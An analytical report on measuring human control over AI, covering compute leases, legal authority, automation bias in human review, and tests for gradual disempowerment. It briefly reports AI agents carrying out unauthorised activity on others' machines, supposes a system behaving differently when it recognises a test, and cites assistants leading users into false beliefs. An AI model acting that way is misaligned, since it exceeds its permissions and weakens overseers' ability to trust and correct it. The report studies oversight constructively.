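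How easily SpaceX could take the chips back depends on the contract, which has changed several times. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* reports that, under the terms described in SpaceX's May filing, either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Musk described a 180-day lease followed by a notice period, and said SpaceX had asked for a short lease because it "might need it back at some point".

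By November the deal had grown to cover more capacity and as much as $120.5 billion in payments up to 2029. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) explains that neither side can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or another before March 2027, and that either side must give 90 days' notice after that. SpaceX therefore can't lawfully take back the capacity until about the end of April 2027 under the first agreement and the end of June 2027 under the second.

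Musk has also claimed the right to take back the compute at any time if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was missing from the formal announcement. If it isn't in the contract either, a court probably wouldn't enforce it.

Even when SpaceX may cancel, cancelling would be expensive. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Cancellation would also hurt Anthropic, whose prospectus describes a shortage of compute as a significant risk.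 An unconfirmed report in November suggested that Anthropic would leave in mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Neither company was reported to have given notice.

Most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are stricter, allowing cancellation only if a serious breach goes uncorrected. If those terms bind both sides, Amazon has less control over the chips it rents to Anthropic than SpaceX will have over Colossus 1 from next spring, a difference that counting chips by owner doesn't capture.

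### Who has a hold on a rented chip?

Besides the owner and the tenant, three others can affect what a rented chip does: the company that supplied it, the state where it is located, and the AI system running on it. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Party | What it can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Choose the next step of its work, within the access it has | Seconds |
| Tenant | Change the work or stop it | Minutes to hours |
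| Owner | Cut the power, or end the lease | Minutes if it breaks the contract, months if it keeps to it |
| State | Order a shutdown, seize the site or restrict exports | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years |
| Chip supplier | Refuse to sell more chips | Months, as the tenant falls behind its rivals |

Whoever rents AI compute usually has the most day-to-day control over how it is used. The main exception is when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI points out that the developer may then earn money from the chips without being able to use them for research instead.

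A supplier can't easily stop chips that are already running, but it can stop a developer from growing. Suppose a developer uses 10% of the world's compute and can't get any more. If the world total triples in a year, as it did in 2025, the developer's share falls to 3.3%.

Few other companies could take the place of the most important suppliers. Akimitsu measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares of a market. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores only 1,410. Advanced chip packaging, where one firm does about 90% of the work, scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them. Akimitsu argues that losing the supply altogether is a much greater danger than a higher price, because each of these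 inputs makes up only a small part of the cost of the final product.

States have the strongest legal powers, but these often work slowly. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2 because SpaceX was running them without the necessary permits. *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, a report on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, called a shutdown likely but added that the court might give SpaceX time to comply. A state also loses much of its control over chips once they leave its territory, as the smuggling into China shows. In early 2026 Chinese companies could even use advanced American chips legally by renting them in other countries. Neither the ownership figures nor the smuggling estimates include this use.

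### Why the human share of compute stays at 100%

Humans legally own 100% of the world's compute. Every chip belongs to a person, a company or a government, and AI systems can't own property. The share is also 100% if we count renters instead of owners, because humans own or govern all the companies that rent the chips.

The share of the world's compute that humans own can stay at 100% through the early stages of a decline in their influence over it. Suppose AI systems choose the work for 1% of the world's chips this year, 20% next year and 70% the year after, without any human checking their choices. Humans would have lost a great deal of influence over compute, but they would still own all the chips. Similarly, a count of eligible voters in Chile was no lower when landlords controlled how their tenants voted.

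The share of compute that humans legally own could begin to fall only if the law let AI systems own chips, or if companies without human owners began to buy them. Even then it would fall slowly. If these new owners bought 10% of all new chips in a year when the world's compute tripled, humans would still own 93% of all compute by the end of that year.

In 2026, AI developers' own agents used machines for purposes the machines' owners had not set, without any change in who owned or rented the chips. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

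OpenAI later paused and restarted its training, which is good evidence that people were still in control. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved a model it had planned to release. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI tightened its security and restarted training on 1 October. Earlier in the year, outside reviewers had found weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

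OpenAI could do all this without owning the chips, because a company that rents chips can stop its own work on them. The pauses would not show up in Epoch AI's user figures either, since Epoch AI counts the chips available to a developer whether or not they are in use.

The pauses were also a fairly easy test of control. OpenAI knew something had gone wrong and could act without anyone else's consent. The September pause covered training and internal use, so the company didn't have to withdraw products customers were paying for. It would be harder to shut down a system that earned billions of dollars a month, especially if the owner, the tenant and the government disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

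## Do humans decide wherever the law says they must?

OpenAI's managers could pause its training because they had the legal right to run the company and the staff carried out their orders. A measure of the human share of legal authority would count such rights, along with offices that only a person may hold and decisions that take effect only with a person's signature, vote or consent. In 2026 humans hold practically all legal authority, because AI systems can't legally hold any. But people with a right to decide sometimes approve whatever someone else has chosen, and they can do the same with an AI system's recommendations.

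### Counting reserved decisions

The share of decisions made by humans depends heavily on whether we count kinds of decision or individual decisions. Suppose an agency makes 100 kinds of decision and the law requires an official's signature for 95 of them. The human share is 95% if each kind counts once. But if the other five kinds make up 900,000 of the agency's million decisions a year, officials sign only 10% of its decisions. This can easily happen with routine work such as tax assessment, which German law has allowed to be fully automatic since 2017. Neither figure accounts for importance, since a signature on a parking permit counts as much as one on a deportation order.

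Veto rights are harder to count, because an official who never uses her veto may agree with every proposal or may have stopped reading them.

### What the law lets AI systems hold

AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't own property, make contracts in their own name or sue. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic person" status for advanced robots, but the European Union never created it. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 to rule out legal personhood for AI. American courts have held that an inventor on a patent must be human. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires company directors to be human.

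Company law may offer a way round these rules. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a limited liability company, a flexible type of American business, could exist without members, as its owners are called. The founder, as the only member, would sign an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign. The company could still own property and make contracts. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern thought founders could avoid this, for example by having two companies own each other. A register would then list an owner for each company, although no human would own either. The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2018) disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes and doubted that courts would accept it.

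*How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans would legally own in full, though they might make almost none of its decisions. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems. The law would recognise a contract or payment only if it carried the certificate, so courts could trace every valid act to an owner.

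Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers software that has lost its owner, such as an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after the record of its owner disappears. If such software runs on a large cloud provider's servers, he would generally give ownership to whoever first gains access and takes custody, with a bounty if the software isn't worth the trouble of claiming. A person would then be the registered owner again and have to pay the tax. But Fagan also expects that owners could leave even broad supervision to machines, so the new owner might make no more of the decisions than the old one did.

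### Emperors and shoguns

For most of the time between 1192 and 1867, Japan's emperors reigned while military rulers called shoguns governed. The emperor appointed each shogun, so in law the shogun's authority came from the court. In practice, the shoguns commanded the warriors, and in 1615 they issued rules for the court that put study first among the emperor's duties.

The shoguns could lose power in the same way. From the early thirteenth century the Hōjō family, officially the shogun's regents, made the main decisions. In 1250 the shogun was a boy of about ten. Someone going by official titles that year would have concluded that the emperor governed Japan or, if they knew about the shoguns, that the boy did.

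### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had an undisputed right to dismiss Sam Altman, and four of its six directors did so on Friday 17 November 2023. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

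The directors could remove Altman but couldn't make employees stay, and late on Tuesday they agreed to take him back. A law firm's review later found that they had acted within their discretion. They still won some concessions because they had the legal right to remove him. Altman accepted an investigation and returned without his board seat, which he didn't regain until the following March. One of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

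### Albania's AI minister

Diella, an Albanian AI system, has much less power than its title of minister suggests. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", as Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* reported. But the decrees that formed his government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

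Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions. The court refused on 8 October 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Its full reasoning followed in November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found nothing in the decrees that made it a cabinet member. They also said that AI can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official who holds a power remains responsible for what AI does in exercising it.

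The request failed largely on procedural grounds, and one judge who agreed with the result complained that the majority had examined questions that no one had raised. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two other judges would have annulled the provisions. The general remarks about AI may therefore be less settled than they sound.

Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that a year after the appointment, Diella had no ministry, staff or budget, and its role in tenders was still unclear. An expert quoted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) called it a standard online service with a human face and a name. In November, after the court's ruling, "Minister Diella" presented a new system of centralised purchasing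 by video and claimed to handle about 20,000 exchanges with citizens a day, according to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. DW points out that other people may write the avatar's script.

A count of cabinet ministers by title would therefore include one AI system, although the law recognises none. The legal count could become the misleading one if officials began to accept Diella's assessments of bids without checking them. Even then, the people who maintain the software might hold some of the power. Pérez reports that the state agency that built Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging.

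### When people check a machine's advice

Officials who must approve a machine's recommendations differ greatly in how often they reject them. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result, but a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Judges in Kentucky were much less likely to follow recommendations. A 2011 law made them consider risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, but Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that they soon began returning to their old habits.

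Overriding an algorithm often does not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked.

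By contrast, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found in a randomised trial in Wisconsin that risk scores did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions. The two studies covered different algorithms and measured mistakes differently, so whether judges should defer probably depends on the algorithm.

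Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the best evidence for human review. For a time, a software fault gave them wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Besides seeing the score, the workers had spoken to the person reporting the concern and could look up the family's records.

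Language models are harder to check because their answers come with reasons that may sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

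Doctors can also gain little from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, written cases favour the model because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

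Conscientious review can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose a machine gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of its mistakes, which is 200, but they also overturn 3% of its 9,500 correct decisions, which is 285. The number of mistakes rises from 500 to 585.

### Why approval becomes a formality

The simplest reason that humans may not decide, even where the law requires it, is that they have too many cases to review. An American health insurer normally needs one of its doctors to review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process. If the figures are right, doctors legally made the rejections but didn't have time to read the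 patients' medical files.

Accurate machines also make reviewers less alert. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an official checks 50 a day, she will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of the actions for which it asked permission. Most of those actions may have been harmless, but someone who has approved hundreds in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully.

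Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine. The workers in Allegheny County had it. An official who sees only an AI system's summary of a file can't notice what the summary omits. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools in drafting the orders, and that the drafts were issued before the usual checks. Lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes because they knew the facts independently.

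The last reason is blame. Polish job-centre staff feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a result and turned out to be wrong. Suppose a wrong override would cost a caseworker 10 units of blame, while approving a wrong recommendation would cost her only 2, because she can say that she followed the system. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the machine is wrong, overriding it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10, or 3, and approving it costs 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. She approves a recommendation that she believes is probably wrong. In general, she will override only if her estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds:

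blame for a wrong override / (blame for a wrong override + blame for a wrong approval)

Here that is 10 / 12, or 83%.

The same incentive can lead people to take more risks when an algorithm recommends them. Alex Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that judges in Kentucky were more lenient when the algorithm explicitly recommended leniency, probably because the recommendation protected them if the defendant committed another crime.

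### What a dormant right is still worth

A right that nobody has used for years can still matter in a crisis. King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy left government to Mussolini for two decades but kept the right to dismiss him. In July 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily and the Grand Council of Mussolini's party had voted against him, the king dismissed Mussolini, and the police arrested him the same day. In Germany, nobody had the right to dismiss Hitler, because he had merged the president's office with his own in 1934. The king's right would have been of little use if the army and police had been loyal to Mussolini, but it gave people who already wanted him gone a lawful way to act together.

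Japan's emperors recovered their authority in a similar way. In 1858 the shogun's government asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty with the United States. He refused, but the government signed anyway, and its opponents rallied around him. The last shogun gave up his powers in 1867. The new government ruled in the name of Kōmei's son Meiji, who was 15, but the men who had overthrown the shogun made most decisions. Reviving human authority over AI systems could likewise give control to a small group of people rather than to the public.

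Courts can also enforce legal duties to involve a person. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A lender therefore couldn't exempt the score from the law just by having an employee make the final refusal. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis for profiling unemployed people, and the government abandoned the system the next year.

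Reserving authority for humans also slows formal change. A legislature would have to vote before an AI system could hold an office, and the research on lobbying found that existing policy is hard to change. This protection is weaker than it seems, because officials can stop reading what they sign without any change in the law.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and by shifting blame to staff who can't control it. He would require an agency to show that human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. His criticism is convincing where reviewers only have to sign off, but it is a reason to test the reviewers rather than abolish their right to refuse.

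### Keeping the right usable

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, with enough capacity to handle obstacles. The paper also notes that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. An official who lets software sort applications may still be in control if she sets the rules, can see the results and can change them.

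More time per case helps most where a mistake would be serious. Suppose 20 reviewers working eight-hour days share 10,000 cases a day. They have less than a minute for each. If they fully re-examine a random 300 instead, they have 32 minutes for each, and if the system is wrong 2% of the time, the sample should contain about six mistakes. This would reveal a systematic fault much sooner than 10,000 hurried approvals. It would do little for people whose cases weren't in the sample, so everyone would still need a right of appeal to someone with time to consider their case.

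Reviewers should form their own view of some cases before they see the machine's answer. Managers can also add cases with known errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Requiring written reasons for a sample of approvals as well as for overrides would spread blame more evenly between the two.

The ability to intervene also depends on having another way to do the work. The Albanian court said it must be possible to suspend a public AI system if its data might be compromised, but an office can hardly do that if it has dismissed everyone who knew the job. Skills may fade even when the staff remain. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth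 fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Regular work without the system would show whether staff could still manage alone and give them practice before an emergency.

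## What should be measured besides resource shares?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence without any sudden takeover, and they propose ways to measure the loss. They acknowledge that this is difficult, partly because there is no outside standard for judging how well an economy or a state serves people. Most of their proposed measures would count what AI systems hold or do. To find out whether people can still change outcomes, researchers would also have to vary what people ask for and check whether the outcomes change.

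### Measures for the economy, culture and the state

These are the main proposals, sorted by what they would count:

| | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Shares of GDP going to labour and to AI; wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | AI systems' ability to persuade people and affect their emotions | None |
| Activity | Major company decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI | Popular content made mainly by humans or by AI; number and depth of relationships with AI | AI's role in legal work, policymaking and security |
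| Effects | None | Influence of AI systems on their users | How far democratic mechanisms change outcomes |

Kulveit and colleagues would also track how complex laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them, and how much AI systems take part in lobbying.

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Suppose a translation company earns £10 million, pays £8 million of it in wages, and then replaces half its translators with AI. Wages fall to £4 million, and everything else counts as income from capital. The labour share would fall just as far if the company halved everyone's pay, but the AI share would rise only if AI replaced the translators. If each translator instead used AI to do twice as much work, there would be no obvious way to divide the income between the translators and the AI. Kulveit and colleagues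 leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

None of the economic measures covers effects. A company in which AI makes 90% of the major decisions may follow its owners' wishes more closely than one in which AI makes 10%.

Existing statistics also cover mostly resources and activity. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, use figures such as the number of industrial robots and corporate investment in AI, which reached $252.3 billion in 2024. They report that there are not yet worldwide data on the tasks people delegate to AI or how often people override it. Some smaller studies exist, such as a survey of 86 AI systems in use, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This figure also measures activity, since the person may have approved whatever the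 system had done.

### Changing what people ask for

The most direct test of influence is to change what people want or instruct and measure how much the outcome changes. Suppose an AI system buys supplies for 200 shops. The owners pick 100 at random and tell the system to prefer local suppliers for those shops and the cheapest suppliers for the rest. If it buys locally 70% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, the difference in instructions changed the rate of local buying by 50 percentage points. If the figures are 70% and 68%, the owners who asked for local suppliers mostly got them, but their instruction made almost no difference.

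*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this property "tracking", meaning that a system's behaviour responds to human reasons. The owners should check invoices rather than the system's summary of its purchases. They should also issue the instruction in the usual way, because a system that recognised a test might behave differently.

Researchers could measure elected officials' influence by comparing towns where a party that promised more buses barely won with towns where it barely lost. Suppose bus spending used to differ by 10% between the two groups, but differs by only 2% once AI systems draft the towns' budgets. If the parties' promises are still as far apart as before, elected officials have probably lost influence over bus spending. Researchers could similarly compare companies where a shareholder proposal won 51% support with companies where it won 49%. Many American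 shareholder proposals are only advisory, so researchers would need to know how often boards ignored them before AI was involved.

A third method is a drill in which people take back a function. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and having no realistic means to restore it. Drills test whether those means still exist. An organisation could switch off its payroll system without telling staff the date in advance, then record how long they take to resume the work and how many mistakes they make. Managers could also order a change during the drill, such as a new overtime rate, to see whether anyone still knows how to make it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends periodically measuring how many planted faults people catch unaided. In a hospital or a power grid, a drill would have to start with a copy of the system or a single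 unit. A successful drill shows that people are able to take over, but doesn't show whether they would be allowed to.

### An agency whose staff stop overriding

In an invented example, a housing agency decides 10,000 applications a month. An AI system recommends a decision on each, and the law requires an official to approve or change it, so humans hold 100% of the formal authority. Over two years, the share of recommendations that officials change falls from 12% to 1%.

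If staff caught nine in ten of the system's mistakes at the start, it was wrong in about 13% of cases. An override rate of 1% now could mean that the system has learned what staff want and is wrong in only about 1% of cases, or that it is as bad as before and staff now catch fewer than one mistake in ten.

The agency can find out with two tests. It first adds some fictitious applications with errors in the recommendations. Later, the director tells staff to put medical need ahead of waiting time, but doesn't change the system's instructions. The new rule should alter 15% of decisions. The expected results are:

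| | System has learned, staff still check (%) | System has not improved, staff have stopped checking (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Override rate before the tests | 1 | 1 |
| Planted errors caught | 90 | 8 |
| Override rate under the new rule | 14 | 2 |

The system may also have improved while staff stopped checking. Staff would then fail both tests, but a careful re-examination of a random sample would find few mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore compares the override rate with the system's measured error rate.

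Staff who miss the planted errors may be unable to find them or may not be looking. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on AI judgement in science, suggests a way to tell. The tester establishes the right answer independently, introduces a single known error, and compares responses to a neutral request with responses to an explicit request to audit. If the agency's staff catch 8% of errors in ordinary work but 85% when told to look for them, they still have the skill. Asking them how carefully they check would be less reliable. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran only generic checks.

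The director could then also give the new rule to the AI system. If the system's recommendations change in the expected 15% of cases, the director has influence over the agency's decisions even though the staff have little. If nothing changes and nobody notices, the director's formal authority over the rule has no effect. The agency should also check whether overrides last, since other software might reverse them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends analysing afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes.

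### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm: a user forms false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask the assistant to write her comment on a planned development, then send it even though it doesn't express her view.

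A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for each of the other two harms was found in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

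Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice won't come back to say so.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against her values, but above average when there were signs of false beliefs. People often can't tell that they have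 been misled, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of their influence.

The rates are approximate and apply to one company's assistant. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the "severe" ones. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect a gradual increase in one person's reliance on Claude over several months.

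### Can human power be calculated?

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the range of goals she could attain, whether or not she currently has them. Someone who is certain to succeed at whichever of four outcomes she chooses has 2 bits of power, and someone with eight to choose from has 3. Uncertain outcomes count for less. Under their suggested setting, a person with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has 0 bits, the same as someone with only one possible outcome. Their total for a population gives the most weight to the least powerful, and adding an all-powerful person does not change it.

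This measure was designed as a goal for AI systems. Using it to track a society would require a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, and nobody has either for an entire economy.

An older measure, called empowerment, ignores goals and measures only how much a person's actions could affect what happens. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. In one example, a person gets 9 bits of empowerment from a board of seven switches that do nothing she cares about, but only 3.7 bits from controls that let her attain any of her four goals, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would give her the switches.

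They also examine what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal from what happens. If someone swaps the wiring of a machine's two buttons without the users knowing, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what each user wanted, although no user gets it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a check that researchers could compute from records of people using an AI system. It compares how often users get what they want with how often the result would satisfy a goal picked at random. Suppose users succeed 80% of the time. If a random goal would be satisfied 25% of the time, the outcomes carry at least 0.96 bits of information about what users wanted. If a random goal would be satisfied 75% of the time, that minimum falls to 0.01 bits, because the system produces results that satisfy most goals whatever users ask for. The check requires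 knowing what each user was trying to achieve. It can also give a high score when users succeed much less often than chance, so researchers have to look at the success rate too.

### How these measures could mislead

Combining several measures into one index would mean choosing weights by hand. Researchers have learned weights for military power from the results of past disputes, but no economy has yet passed from human to AI control, so there are no comparable results to learn from. Gondauri and Batiashvili report their indicators separately because a single index could hide the differences between them, and that seems better here too. A measure like the Lowy Institute's power gap would miss a decline that affected every country equally.

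People may also game any measure that becomes a target. If the housing agency required staff to override 5% of recommendations, staff could meet the target by overturning good ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing individual cases alongside correction rates. A government could similarly make its laws look simpler by leaving the details to software. For the same reason, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would use their check to monitor an AI system but not to train it.

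An average can hide large differences between people. In the housing agency, the director might be able to change every decision while applicants can't get even an obvious mistake corrected. Helping one person can also reduce another's power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a simulation study in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the environments tested. Researchers should therefore repeat the changed-instructions test with people in different positions. They should also take care when testing groups, because having all the members ask for the same thing leaves out the mobilisation discount.

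People can be satisfied with outcomes they have no influence over. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime and better public services, in which people still vote but their votes have little effect on major decisions. Surveys might find that these citizens were content. A better test of their influence would be an election in which they chose something the state's AI systems would not otherwise have done.

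Even the changed-instructions test can fail if AI systems shape what people want. Suppose an assistant persuades most of a town's residents to support a new road, they vote for it, and the council builds it. The residents would appear to have had full influence because the outcome followed their vote. Researchers could ask a random sample of residents to write down their views before consulting the assistant, then compare the council's decision with those views too. This comparison would still miss the effect of earlier conversations, so researchers would need to record residents' views before they began to rely on the assistant.
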